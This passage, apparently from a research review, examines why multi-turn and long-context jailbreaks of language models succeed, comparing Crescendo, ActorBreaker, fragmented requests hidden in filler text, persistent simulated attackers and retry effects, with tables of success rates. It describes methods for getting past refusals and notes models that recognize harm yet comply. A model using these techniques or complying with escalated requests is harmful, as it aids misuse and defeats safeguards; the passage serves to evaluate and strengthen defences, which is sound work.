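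They then trained probes on the total movement of a model's activations along a learned direction over a conversation. On the split requests, these probes exceeded 80% accuracy after three turns and 90% at their best, across six models with up to 70 billion parameters. That is well below the 99% that Bullwinkel and colleagues reached on single-turn examples, but it shows that the activations of larger models also carry a usable signal.

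Results from a production model are less encouraging. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included multi-turn attacks that began innocently and escalated, but the probe they selected still missed 26.3% of such attacks in testing, compared with 8.6% of short ones. A simpler probe, which averaged its scores over all tokens, missed 63.3% of the multi-turn attacks and 13.7% of the short ones.

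Another probe missed only 5.4% of the multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the conversations by reading their text, missed 13.5% of multi-turn attacks and 8.6% of short ones. Escalating conversations were therefore harder to judge from the text as well as from the activations.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reports a similar problem with a detector based on gradients, which measure how a model's parameters would have to change to make a given reply more likely. The detector did well when the harmless dialogues were synthetic but much worse when they were real. Successful Crescendo attacks remained hard to distinguish from the real harmless dialogues.

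### Context can change what a direction means

Other kinds of context can also shift a model's representations. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) placed examples of a model answering harmful requests before a new harmful request. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the new request's representation was on the harmful side of the boundary after one example but on the harmless side after 16.

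The examples in that experiment were openly harmful, so innocent content can't explain the shift. But the boundary, like the refusal direction, may mix harmfulness with refusal, so a move to the "harmless" side could just mean that the model has become more likely to comply.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found changes of this kind in Gemma 3 27B, a larger model than the one Bullwinkel and colleagues used. They trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, then had the model read a scripted conversation in which it appeared to make strange spiritual claims about itself. On questions related to the conversation, the probe began to score false answers as true and true ones as false, but its results on general science questions stayed about the same.

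The model's answers also changed. Its accuracy on related questions fell from 78% without the conversation to 0% after it, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. A probe can therefore pass a check on general knowledge and still give the wrong result on the subject of the conversation.

The effect was similar when another model had written the script. But the model's representations changed much less when it read a science-fiction story that it had supposedly written at the user's request. Lampinen and colleagues think that the model adapts to the role it seems to be playing. This suggests that framing matters as well as content, since material presented as the model's own position had more effect than similar material presented as fiction.

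The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4-billion-parameter version. If representations of harm also change less in smaller models, results from an 8-billion-parameter model may understate the effect of a conversation on larger ones.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested for a causal link by altering the activations of three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They first recorded each model's activations while it answered as its usual self and while it played many different characters. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction along which they could measure how close the model was to its default assistant persona. In some conversations the model moved away from that persona and began to give harmful or bizarre replies. When the researchers kept its activations within the normal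 range along this direction, such replies became less common and the model's abilities did not decline.

But persona drift may not explain Crescendo. Lu and colleagues found it mainly when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on itself. Practical questions and other well-defined tasks kept the model close to its default persona, and a Crescendo dialogue can consist entirely of such questions. A similar intervention on the harmfulness direction, applied just before the final answer, would test whether the shift that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured helps the attack succeed or only accompanies it.

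## Is the problem the length of the context or intent that is never stated?

Xu and colleagues say multi-turn attacks succeed because long exchanges drift away from the short ones in safety data. That could mean three things. A long exchange has more text than a typical training example, it has more turns, and its harmful aim may become clear only when the model combines several messages. Attacks often combine all three, but each can occur without the others. A user can paste in a whole novel and then make one plainly harmful request, repeat a short request ten times, or write a short prompt in which two ordinary sentences imply a crime that neither mentions.

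Each possibility calls for different training data. If length causes the failures, developers could pad the refusal examples they already have. If multiple turns cause them, developers need dialogues. If the difficulty lies in inferring the user's aim, they need examples whose parts look harmless separately, and those could be quite short. The probe experiments hint that the turns themselves matter little, because merging a Crescendo conversation into one message barely changed how the model represented the final answer.

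### More text around a stated request

Long prompts became a safety concern with many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic described in 2024. The attacker fills a prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, then asks a new one. The success rate can rise with the number of examples, but each example both lengthens the prompt and gives the model a pattern to continue, so the attack doesn't isolate the effect of length. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* cites a 2025 follow-up which suggests that length matters by itself, even when the added text is harmless or meaningless repetition.

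That paper's own tests used filler with no such pattern. Each of 100 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection was inserted at a random point in text from unrelated books. A neutral instruction at the end told the model to work from the inserted material. Fifteen models were tested on each request with no filler, in a 16,000-token context, and in a 64,000-token context. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 5 for how fully it met the harmful request, and any score below 5 counted as safe.

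Without filler, all 15 models gave a safe answer to every request. The average share of safe answers fell to 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash accounts for more than half of the drop at 64,000 tokens. Its share fell to 55%, while the other 14 models averaged 97%. So for most models, extra text did little to weaken refusals of an explicitly stated request.

However, a model can also score as safe because it missed a harmful request. In a control with harmless requests, GPT-OSS-20B identified a single stated request 95% of the time without filler but only 75% of the time at 64,000 tokens. If it overlooked harmful requests as often, part of its 99% safety score at that length would come from not noticing them.

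Length had less predictable effects on agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools and both harmful and harmless tasks. They chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that poor planning would not limit the results, and then added as many as 200,000 tokens of padding.

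When random tokens were placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate for harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%. At 200,000 tokens, it was about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but about half its starting value according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, then more often as the prompt approached the model's 128,000-token limit.

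These changes in refusal rates didn't match how much harm the agents could do. Grok 4 Fast refused less often in long contexts, but its performance on harmful tasks also collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and at 200,000 it could no longer complete even the harmless ones. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. It refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, although its performance was still getting worse.

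The position of the padding mattered as well as its length. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost performance more slowly when the padding came before the task. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models handle an instruction less reliably when a lot of text separates it from the point where they start acting. They also found that a small share of refusals came only after the agent had begun to use its tools. In a real system, such an agent could have gathered information or changed something before it refused.

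### Refusing and failing to answer

Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the new refusals. A model may decline a task because it has lost track of it, and a judge checking for refusals may not distinguish this from a refusal caused by safety training.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) measured this kind of non-answer with questions unrelated to harm. He wrote a program to generate a reference book about an imaginary universe, with 8,780 named star systems, guilds and creatures. Because every fact was invented, a model could find the answers only in the text. He gave five models excerpts of different lengths and asked some questions containing a false detail, such as the wrong diameter for a star. The model could correct the mistake, agree with it or decline to answer.

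Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none of these questions with 2,000 tokens of text, 70% with 64,000 and 90% with 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 15% at 2,000 tokens and 79% at 512,000. Gemini 3.5 Flash varied less, with a peak of 35% at 256,000. The models almost never agreed with the false details at any length.

Haiku evidently could still retrieve the facts, since at 64,000 tokens it correctly answered at least 98% of plain questions about the same kind of entry. Eliav found that non-answers rose most sharply near the longest context each model could use, and concluded that this was a separate problem from inventing facts or giving in to the user.

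Counting tasks that an agent abandons out of confusion as refusals could distort a safety measurement. Suppose an agent refuses 5 of 100 harmful tasks because it recognizes the harm. With a long context, it still recognizes the same five, but it also gives up on 35 others because it is confused. Its refusal rate rises from 5% to 40%, as GPT-4.1-nano's did, though it is no better at recognizing harm. To detect this, researchers have to compare refusals of harmful tasks with refusals of matched harmless tasks at the same context length.

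### When the model has to work out the aim

The book experiment also included versions in which no sentence stated the harmful request. The researchers had a language model split each request into fragments, then scattered them through the filler. They used three arrangements. In the first, two fragments completed each other. In the second, three fragments formed a chain in which each depended on the one before it. In the third, the model being tested had to infer an idea that linked four fragments but that none of them named. The final instruction was the same as before.

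The table gives the percentage of safe answers. The three columns for inferred aims average the results of the three arrangements.

| Model | Stated request, 64,000 tokens | Inferred aim, no filler | Inferred aim, 16,000 tokens | Inferred aim, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 85 | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 75 | 74 | 71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 72 | 50 | 61 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking | 100 | 44 | 64 | 60 |
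| MiniMax-M2 | 100 | 75 | 53 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 81 | 60 | 52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99 | 89 | 67 | 48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 99 | 58 | 45 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98 | 91 | 58 | 40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97 | 33 | 27 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92 | 36 | 22 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91 | 8 | 19 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 | 27 | 5 | 6 |
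| Average | 95 | 55 | 43 | 42 |

Splitting up the request caused most of the drop, and a longer context made it worse. Splitting lowered the average from 100% to 55% in a prompt with only a few sentences, one user message and no filler. Extending the context to 64,000 tokens with filler lowered it by another 13 points, compared with 5 points when the request was stated.

Even the 13 points may not be an effect of length itself. Twelve of the 15 models were less safe at 64,000 tokens than without filler, but nearly all of the average decline had happened by 16,000. From 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, seven models became less safe, seven became safer and one stayed the same. Adding filler also separated fragments that had been next to each other. Models might recognize a harmful aim less easily when its parts are far apart, whether the gap is 5,000 tokens or 20,000. The researchers did find that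 the fragments' position in the text made little difference.

A model could again have given a safe answer because it was confused, so the researchers also split up harmless requests in the same way. GPT-OSS-20B worked out the aim of these requests at least 95% of the time in every arrangement and at every length. With the four-fragment arrangement at 64,000 tokens, it worked out the aim of every harmless request but gave safe answers to only 40% of the harmful requests. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern.

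Claude Haiku 4.5's results barely changed with length, but they are harder to interpret. The model declined 70% of Eliav's harmless questions at about the same length, so some of its safe answers may have been non-answers rather than a sign of robust safety training.

The comparison between stated and inferred aims has its own weakness. A stated request contained only the request, while the fragments could contain technical details that belonged in the answer. Given fragments, the model therefore had less to supply, and its task resembled summarizing a document. A model might comply with such a task more often than it would provide the same information from memory, even if it recognized the aim equally well in both cases, so the 45-point gap probably overstates the effect of inference alone. Crescendo attacks are similar, because the model's earlier replies already contain much of the material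 for the last one.

A separate model checked all 300 sets of fragments. It found no fragment that stated the full request, but 161 sets had at least one that hinted at harm. The tested models therefore often completed the task despite a partial warning.

### Noticing the harm

The models may have scored low on safety because they detected the harm and complied anyway, or because they never detected it. GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought give a rough count of each case. The researchers set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high and classified its answers to the split requests at 16,000 tokens.

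| Reasoning effort | Safe (%) | Harm not recognized (%) | Complied with a warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 73 | 20 |
| Medium | 60 | 22 | 18 |
| High | 76 | 13 | 10 |

At low reasoning effort, most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures came from not recognizing that the aim was harmful. This differs from the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach studied, where models usually noted the harm and then found an excuse to answer. With more reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B missed the harm less often. The share of answers that came with a warning also fell, but less sharply. These counts don't prove that better recognition caused the improvement, because more reasoning could have changed the model's behaviour in other ways.

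GPT-OSS-120B also benefited from more reasoning, especially in long contexts. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its share of safe answers from 72% to 92% without filler and from 12% to 63% at 64,000 tokens. At low effort, the four-fragment arrangement was the most dangerous of the three arrangements. One possible reason is that the model uses most of its limited reasoning to work out the aim and has little left to judge it.

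Safety training also helped, but it didn't close the gap between stated requests and inferred aims. Two published methods for making reasoning models safer each raised a 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers to stated requests from 72% to 100%. On inferred aims, one method raised the share from 34% to 82% and the other only to 55%. Both methods also sharply increased over-refusals.

These results, like those for Crescendo, suggest that the training data lacks examples whose harmful aim becomes clear only when several parts are read together. Adding very long examples would not help if each one stated its harmful request openly.

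### A user who keeps asking

Every model in the book experiment received only one message, so the experiment doesn't show how additional turns affect a model's replies. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) examines what happens when a user persists with a harmful request. The study tested three open models on two requests, one for specialized medical advice that should come from a professional and one for dangerous information about making weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user, with instructions to keep pursuing the request. The classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

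For short conversations, the researchers built complete trees. The model wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two responses to each reply, and so on for eleven messages. Each tree contained 2¹¹ = 2,048 conversations, and the researchers built ten trees for each model and request. Complete trees would be too large for long conversations, so for those they followed 2,500 single paths per model and request up to message 101.

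The paper's "depth" counts messages from both sides after the opening request, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. The table shows the percentage of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
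| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

The share of safe replies began to fall around depth 3 or 4, as early as the model's second reply. In one tree for Llama and the medical request, it fell from nearly 100% to about 45% by depth 11. The average at that depth across all models and requests was 49%. The first-reply figures are less precise than the others because they come from only 20 replies, two from each of ten trees.

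More chances to fail can't explain this decline. If a model had a fixed 10% chance of an unsafe reply each time, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in six would be 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%, but the share of safe replies would stay at 90% at every depth. Salmani and Lewis found that this share fell with depth, so something about the conversation made later replies less safe.

Length seems unlikely to explain the whole decline. The average fell by about 47 points over the five replies after the first, then by only 19 points over the next 45 replies. If each exchange added a similar amount of text, length alone should have caused a more gradual decline. Eleven messages is also a short conversation by current standards, and in the book experiment, far more text hardly affected most models' answers to stated requests.

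The user's messages did not become steadily more harmful either. After the first 30 or 40 messages, the classifier labelled about half or more of them safe, yet the model's replies kept getting less safe. Salmani and Lewis think that earlier requests, partial concessions and unsafe replies remain in the context and make further compliance more likely, though they note that their results don't show accumulated context is the only cause. A message can also look harmless to a classifier but pursue the original aim implicitly, through a vague reference to something said earlier. The later part of the conversation then tests whether the model can infer that aim as well as whether it can resist repeated requests.

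The conversations also continued after the model's first unsafe reply, whereas most attacks stop once they succeed. A low figure at depth 101 could mean that more and more conversations eventually go wrong, or that a model rarely recovers after its first failure. These problems call for different remedies, but they can't be distinguished from the average rates. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future evaluations record the time to the first unsafe reply and any recovery afterwards.

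The study used only two requests, too few to show how common the problem is. The labels also depend on one classifier, and an increasingly hostile conversation may influence it. Some replies to the medical request may be ordinary health information that a person could reasonably want.

Three conversations of equal length would help separate the remaining explanations. The harmful request would follow one long message of unrelated text in the first, many short, harmless exchanges in the second, and a series of attempts to get the same information, all of which the model had refused, in the third. If the model complied more often in the second case than in the first, the number of turns would matter. If it complied more often in the third than in the second, pressure from the user would matter even without an earlier unsafe reply to build on.

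### OpenAI's reports on long conversations

OpenAI has acknowledged a similar problem in ordinary use, where the user may be in distress and isn't trying to defeat a safeguard. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) states that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that some effects of its safety training may weaken as a conversation gets longer. The model might direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages.

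The company that made the statement trains the model and can examine real conversations, but it gave no figures and didn't identify a cause. Its example involves many turns and a lot of text. It may also require inference, since a later question could be dangerous only because of what the person said hours earlier.

OpenAI's first response, announced a week later in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, was a plan to send sensitive ChatGPT conversations to reasoning models. That would make sense if those models are better at connecting a request with its context, as GPT-OSS-120B was at higher reasoning effort.

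In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported the first results. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in a test built from long conversations that it expected to be difficult. In a separate test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 scored 91%, up from 77% for the previous version. The two tests used different conversations, so the higher figure for long conversations doesn't show that length had become an advantage. OpenAI also compared models on long conversations in which the user explicitly asked for self-harm instructions, and found that the updated model's safety held up better as the conversations went on.

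The next update dealt with intent that users don't state. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to use earlier signs of distress or harmful intent when it interprets a later request that looks ordinary. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates or say whether these were relative changes or percentage points, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 40% to 90%.

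The company also began to give ChatGPT short notes about serious safety concerns from a user's earlier conversations. A model can't infer an aim from text it never receives, however well it handles long contexts. With these changes, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant in tests that spanned several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in which usually no single message reveals the user's harmful intent, but the conversation as a whole can. The tests cover self-harm and violence. OpenAI ran them with and without safety information from other conversations and reports significant gains on all of them.

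## How much of the success comes from turns, and how much from repeated tries?

A conversation gives an attacker more tries as well as more context. If the model refuses a message, the attacker can reword it, go back a step or start again, and most evaluations record a success if any of these tries works. A high success rate for a multi-turn attack may therefore partly reflect the number of tries. A judge that counts partial answers as successes may also raise the rate.

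Some of the early evidence that several turns work better than one came from human attackers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, try 240 harmful requests on four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. On the three open-source defences, the red teamers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated single-turn attacks combined. On the fourth, a closed model called Cygnet, they succeeded on 70% of requests, although its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. On HarmBench requests, 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn.

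But the red teamers had other advantages over the automated attacks. Up to three of them worked on each request for as long as 30 minutes each, with no limit on the number of messages, and they could change how random the model's answers were. A dialogue also counts as multi-turn if the model refuses the first message and then answers a reworded version of it, so the share of successes that depended on something said earlier could be lower than 92%. Li, Han and colleagues warned against treating their results as a one-to-one comparison, and suggested that future work could limit red teamers to a single turn.

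### What ten tries are worth

Repetition alone can turn a weak attack into one with a high success rate. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attack works 15% of the time and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of 10 tries works is 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80. Counting any success in 10 tries would therefore give a reported success rate of about 80%, even if every try were a separate single message.

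*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that single-turn attacks succeed 35% of the time and five-turn attacks 86% of the time. It attributes the difference to gradual steering and to the weakening of the model's defences during the dialogue. But if each of five independent tries had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵), so the extra tries alone could account for the whole difference.

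However, the formula tends to overstate how much repeated tries help, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose each try succeeds 30% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half. The average success rate for a single try is still 15%. After ten tries, the attack has succeeded on about 97% of the easier half and none of the harder half, which gives 49% overall instead of the 80% the formula predicts.

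*MultiBreak* reports that repeated tries more than doubled the success rate of dialogues from another public dataset against Qwen3-8B, from 14.8% on the first try to 26.7% within five tries and 32.1% within ten. Each try sent the same messages, so only the randomness of the model's replies could change the outcome. If every dialogue had had a 14.8% chance of success on each independent try, 80% would have succeeded within ten.

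Extra tries can bring only a modest gain on a strong model, even when the attacker rewrites the prompt after each failure. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) tested an attack that revises its prompts using a judge's feedback. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 14% with five queries to 31% with 40. Eight independent rounds of five queries, each with a 14% chance of success, would have given 70%.

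Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, correct the simple formula by letting p vary between requests. They describe this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The expected success rate after n tries is then

1 − E[(1 − p)ⁿ],

where E means the average over all requests. From 100 samples, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. They also found that the benefit of more tries differed between cases, so two attacks with the same success rate on the first try can be far apart after a thousand.

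This makes it hard to tell whether *AutoAdv*'s success came from turns or from repeated tries. If its requests varied in difficulty, five plain repeats would have succeeded less than 88% of the time, and rewording or dialogue may have produced the remaining successes. Only a test of a single-turn attacker with the same number of tries could settle the question.

### Five attacks under the same conditions

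Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured in *MT-JailBench* how much the results of multi-turn attacks depend on the search budget and the judge. They ran five attacks on four models with 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attacks were Crescendo, ActorBreaker, X-Teaming, Chain of Attack (which moves closer to the request in planned steps) and Foot-in-the-Door (which builds on small concessions).

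With a generous budget, each attack used its published settings and could send the target up to 50 messages. With the limited budget, each attack could send at most ten messages and retry a turn at most three times, and it could not restart. The researchers also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule, under which an attack succeeded only if three different judges agreed.

The table gives success rates in percent. "Both" means the limited budget and three judges.

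| Attack | GPT-4o, own settings | GPT-4o, limited budget | GPT-4o, three judges | GPT-4o, both | GPT-5, own settings | GPT-5, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 | 24.1 | 18.3 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 | 81.1 | 11.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 | 35.2 | 10.7 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 71.1 | 7.6 |
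| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 | 56.6 | 25.2 |

With their own settings, Chain of Attack did best on GPT-4o and Crescendo came fourth. When the attacks had a limited budget and the other judges had to agree that they succeeded, Crescendo came first and Chain of Attack's success rate fell by more than half. Foot-in-the-Door lost only 7.5 points from the limited budget but 69 from requiring the other judges to agree, so its original score came mostly from a lenient judge. ActorBreaker, which can switch to a new line of conversation when one fails, depended more on repeated tries and lost 34 points under the limited budget.

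Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4o changed little under either control. Its five-point gain with a smaller budget is probably due to chance, since a success rate near 75% on 159 requests has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

GPT-5 was much harder to jailbreak, and the controls had a larger effect, cutting the average success rate of the five attacks from 54% to 15%. Chain of Attack's success rate fell from 81.1% to 45.9% with the limited budget, and to 20.8% with the generous budget and three judges. With both controls, X-Teaming had the highest success rate, at 25.2%. GPT-5 also has safety classifiers, so these figures may reflect the whole system rather than the model alone.

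The strictest figures probably understate how often the attacks obtained harmful answers. If three judges each recognized 90% of the harmful answers and made their mistakes independently, all three would recognize only 73% of them (0.9³). Attackers can also restart a conversation, so results obtained without restarts are useful for comparing methods but don't measure the actual danger.

In *MT-JailBench*, the two controls together cut ActorBreaker's average success rate across four models from 53% to 17%. This drop matters for the claim that multi-turn attacks work on many models, because ActorBreaker was the only multi-turn attack in the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, where it averaged 61%.

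The controls did not, however, change how evenly ActorBreaker's successes were spread across the four models. The concentration index used by Xu and colleagues works out to 0.261 both with and without the controls, equivalent to an even spread over about 3.8 models. Search and lenient judging may explain much of how often the attack works, but they don't explain why it works about equally well on different models.

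Zhang and colleagues also replaced parts of Crescendo with parts of the other attacks. Changing how Crescendo wrote messages lowered its success substantially, and changing how it revised failed messages or decided when to retry had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under both controls, write each message after reading the model's previous reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance.

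Adapting messages to the target's replies therefore seems to help. But this doesn't require a continuing conversation, since PAIR also uses the target's replies to rewrite its single prompts. *MT-JailBench* includes no single-turn attack, so its results can't show how much of Crescendo's 67.3% a single-turn attacker would have achieved with ten tries.

The problem extends beyond multi-turn attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on success rates that don't measure the same thing.

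### How much of a dialogue does an attack need?

Another way to separate the effect of repeated tries from the effect of conversation is to remove the early messages from a successful attack and see whether it still works. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) sent only the last few attacker messages, unchanged, in a new conversation where the target wrote new replies.

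Let vⱼ be the judge's score for the original attack at turn j, and let uₖ be the score when only the last k messages up to that turn are sent again. The effective horizon H is the smallest k for which

uₖ ≥ vⱼ − ε,

where ε is the largest drop in score that the researchers allow. The effective-horizon ratio is H / j. In one five-turn attack, the original dialogue reached the highest score, 5 out of 5. The last message alone scored 4, but the last two together scored 5. The effective horizon was therefore 2 and the ratio 2/5 = 0.4.

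The tests covered successful attacks by X-Teaming on Llama-3.3-70B and by TROJail, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, on Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks could last up to five turns, and those with at least three had an average ratio of about 0.5 to 0.6. In a larger X-Teaming run, 111 successful five-turn attacks had an average ratio of 0.51, or between two and three messages out of five.

A two-turn attack has a ratio of 0.5 if it needed only its last message and 1 if it needed both. The averages were 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail, so about 54% and 64% of these attacks, respectively, needed only the last message. Most benchmarks would count those attacks as multi-turn successes, although the last message alone was enough once the attacker had found it.

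The discarded messages may still have been needed to find the later ones. An attacker can learn from the target's early replies which approach is likely to work, even if the final attack doesn't need those replies as context. In that case, the early turns serve the same purpose as failed single-turn tries.

In longer attacks, the final message often needed one or two earlier messages to work. Some of this could be a conversational weakness, where the earlier exchange makes the harmful request seem acceptable. But a message that asks the model to expand on its last answer would also fail alone, because there would be no answer to expand on. The ratio doesn't distinguish between these cases.

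Repeated tries can also distort the measure. For a five-turn attack, the researchers can test four shorter sequences and keep the shortest one that works. If each had a 50% chance of success regardless of its length, at least one would work 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), and the attack would seem to need less history than it did. Wei, Lee and Erichson acknowledge that the result depends on the judge and that repeating each test would give a more robust estimate.

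They found something similar when they trained a defence. TurnGate reads the conversation so far and decides at each turn whether to let it continue. In its original training, each decision gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards of all later decisions. The researchers changed how many later turns counted. If rᵢ is the reward at turn i, the training signal for that turn became

Aᵢ = rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + rᵢ₊ₖ,

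stopping early if the conversation ended. With K = 0, only the current turn's reward counted.

At TurnGate's usual threshold for blocking a conversation, versions trained with longer reward windows generally seemed to do better. The advantage almost disappeared when the researchers used separate data to choose a suitable threshold for each version. The version trained only on current rewards scored 0.661 and the one trained on all later rewards scored 0.664, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures both blocking harmful dialogues at the right turn and leaving harmless ones alone.

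The result suggests that a defence can learn when to block a conversation without assigning credit for an outcome to decisions made many turns earlier. It doesn't show that a defence can ignore the history, because both versions read the whole conversation before each decision.

### One turn against several

*MultiBreak* is a benchmark of 10,389 attack dialogues, each two to six turns long. The researchers compared these dialogues with single-turn attacks that a separate program, ADV-LLM, generated for the same harmful requests. The dialogues succeeded more often on the first try, and the difference grew with the number of turns. In categories where single-turn attacks did worst, six-turn dialogues raised the success rate by as much as 44.8%.

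However, the researchers had already selected the multi-turn dialogues for success. To build the benchmark, they repeatedly generated dialogues, tested them on four open models, and kept those that succeeded in at least 75% of the combinations of model and judge. They describe no such selection for the single-turn attacks. The two sets also came from different generators, so the comparison can't separate the effect of extra turns from the effect of using a better generator.

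The automated judges also made errors. When people checked a sample of the answers, Llama Guard had flagged as harmful 60% of the harmless ones from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 56% of those from Qwen3-8B, but only 2% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1-mini made fewer such mistakes on the first two models, but overall its labels differed from people's far more often. An increase in measured success could therefore come partly from more false alarms.

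A smaller test in the same paper seems to avoid the selection problem. The researchers took 50 harmful requests from outside the benchmark, sent them unchanged, and then had their attack generators turn them into dialogues. Averaged over three models, the plain requests succeeded 10% of the time, dialogues of two to six turns succeeded 17.5% of the time, and dialogues of seven to ten turns succeeded 16.5% of the time. The dialogues did somewhat better, but adding more turns didn't help. Plain requests are also a weak comparison, because they involve no jailbreak.

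*David vs. Goliath* (2026) made a fairer comparison by training single-turn and multi-turn attackers in the same way, with one AI agent learning to jailbreak another. The attacker limited to one message reached a peak success rate of 73.1%, and the one allowed up to three turns reached 77.4%. The single-turn attacker could write much longer messages, but its prompts ended up about as short as the other's. Three turns may be too few for gradual escalation, though, and attacks on agents may differ from attacks on ordinary chat models.

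*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a pilot study of more recent models, also found little benefit from persistence. It ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four succeeded, three of them in the first round. The fourth succeeded in the second round, after the attacker gave a different purpose for the same request. In the unsuccessful conversations, the models tended to settle into refusals by the later rounds.

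In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, by contrast, replies became less safe as the conversation went on. The models were different, and Owiredu-Ashley ended each conversation at its first success, so no later replies could build on an unsafe one. The attacker was also trained only on single-turn examples and sometimes drifted from its goal. Fifteen conversations with such an attacker can't show that the newer models resist skilful escalation.

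*Break Me If You Can* (2026) found that two multi-turn attacks needed fewer queries per success than two single-turn ones, which is evidence against the idea that multi-turn attacks work simply by making more attempts. However, its query totals include calls to the attacker's own model.

### What is left for the conversation itself

A better test of a conversational weakness holds constant the amount of search or the content of the attack. In their survey of multi-turn attacks, Li and colleagues compared attacks with matched increases in context length and number of queries, and found evidence that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organized the harmful aim across turns than on those increases. Their experiments covered attacks that follow a single line of dialogue, including gradual escalation, so the results directly challenge the view that such attacks work only by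 giving the attacker more tries.

However, multi-turn attacks may not need separate turns. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that many remain effective when condensed into one message, although its headline figures count the best of three condensed versions of each attack.

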